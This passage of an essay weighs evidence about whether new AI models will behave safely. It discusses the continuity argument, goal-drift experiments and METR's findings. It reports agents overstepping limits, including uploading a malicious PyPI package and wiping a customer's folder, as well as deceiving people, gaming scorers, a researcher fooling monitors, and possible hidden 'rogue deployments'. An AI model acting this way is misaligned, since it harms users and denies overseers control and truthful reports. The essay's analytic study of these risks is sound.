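Companies can also argue that because earlier models worked for months without doing anything terrible, the next one probably will too. Anthropic makes a careful version of this continuity argument. It says that if Claude Opus 4.6 or its predecessors had been pursuing hidden bad goals, heavy use would have produced warning signs, because those models weren't good enough at hiding things. No such signs appeared, so Anthropic concludes that its way of building models tends not to produce such goals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and says that Anthropic admits as much. Anthropic itself says it gives the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview is a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases, but still gives it some weight.

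The argument works well when little changes. If the storage company has run 10,000 clean jobs with the same model, scaffold and kind of files, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03% per job, provided that the jobs are independent and someone would have noticed a failure. When the company adopts a new model, those jobs are evidence only about the old one. It needs to know how often new releases turn out badly, and the sample for that is the number of releases. After five uneventful releases, even a 45% chance that any given release goes wrong would be consistent with the record at the same level of confidence. The chance is presumably lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from other evidence.

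Events since April allow a better test. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude had taken harmful actions on the real internet, and found that the model tended to disregard evidence that its surroundings were real and was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Anthropic says that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. Readers of those cards could therefore have expected a model to ignore limits to finish its task, but not how serious the failure would become. Small lapses in one model are a good reason to expect similar lapses in the next, which may be more serious.

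Mallen adds that as models grow more capable, companies can't keep using the lack of past failures as the main evidence that the next step is safe, since better planning and stealth are what would make spread possible. He also doubts the more hopeful argument that a model with bad goals would give itself away through clumsy, badly timed attempts. A model with no good opportunity might not try at all, and the record would then stay clean until an attempt had a fair chance of working. He allows that a model whose bad goal concerns only its present task might take the risk, since it can't wait for a better moment.

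Anthropic thinks much of the remaining risk of behaviour its tests didn't bring out comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as a new scaffold that draws out behaviour nobody has seen before. For natural triggers, this is probably the most important exception to the continuity argument, because a new scaffold changes what the model reads without changing the model.

### Evidence of good behaviour

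Researchers are less likely to publish papers about ordinary runs without failures than about failures, so there is less reassuring evidence than there should be. In the most reassuring of the drift experiments, newer models showed near-zero drift under pressure, but each was tested in only ten runs.

The same models did less well when Menon and colleagues gave them the task with a temporary goal and no takeover. Unlike GPT-4o mini, they all noticed that the goal had changed, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to pursue the new one fully. Wording also mattered in the takeover test, where GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently when the prompt stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including the shares it already held, but struggled when the prompt left this out. Some of what looks like drift is therefore an agent making a reasonable guess about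 an unclear instruction. That is reassuring about the model, but the problem can still arise in real work because most real instructions are unclear somewhere.

The broadest evidence comes from METR, which had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and cheating in METR's own tests, and gives little weight to staged demonstrations. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them, and some of these actions were egregious. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

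The finding depends on what the companies and METR were able to notice. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and METR found that the most advanced models still need to reason in words on hard tasks. A long campaign for power would therefore be difficult to hide at present. The lack of known cases is real but limited evidence that there are few or none. METR also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, but expected more robust ones to become much more plausible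 within months.

The July incidents fit METR's description, which was published before they happened. OpenAI's agents were trying to beat a scorer, and AISI's were trying to solve an exercise. Similarly, the storage agent could wipe a customer's folder because it was short of space and had been told to finish by Friday.
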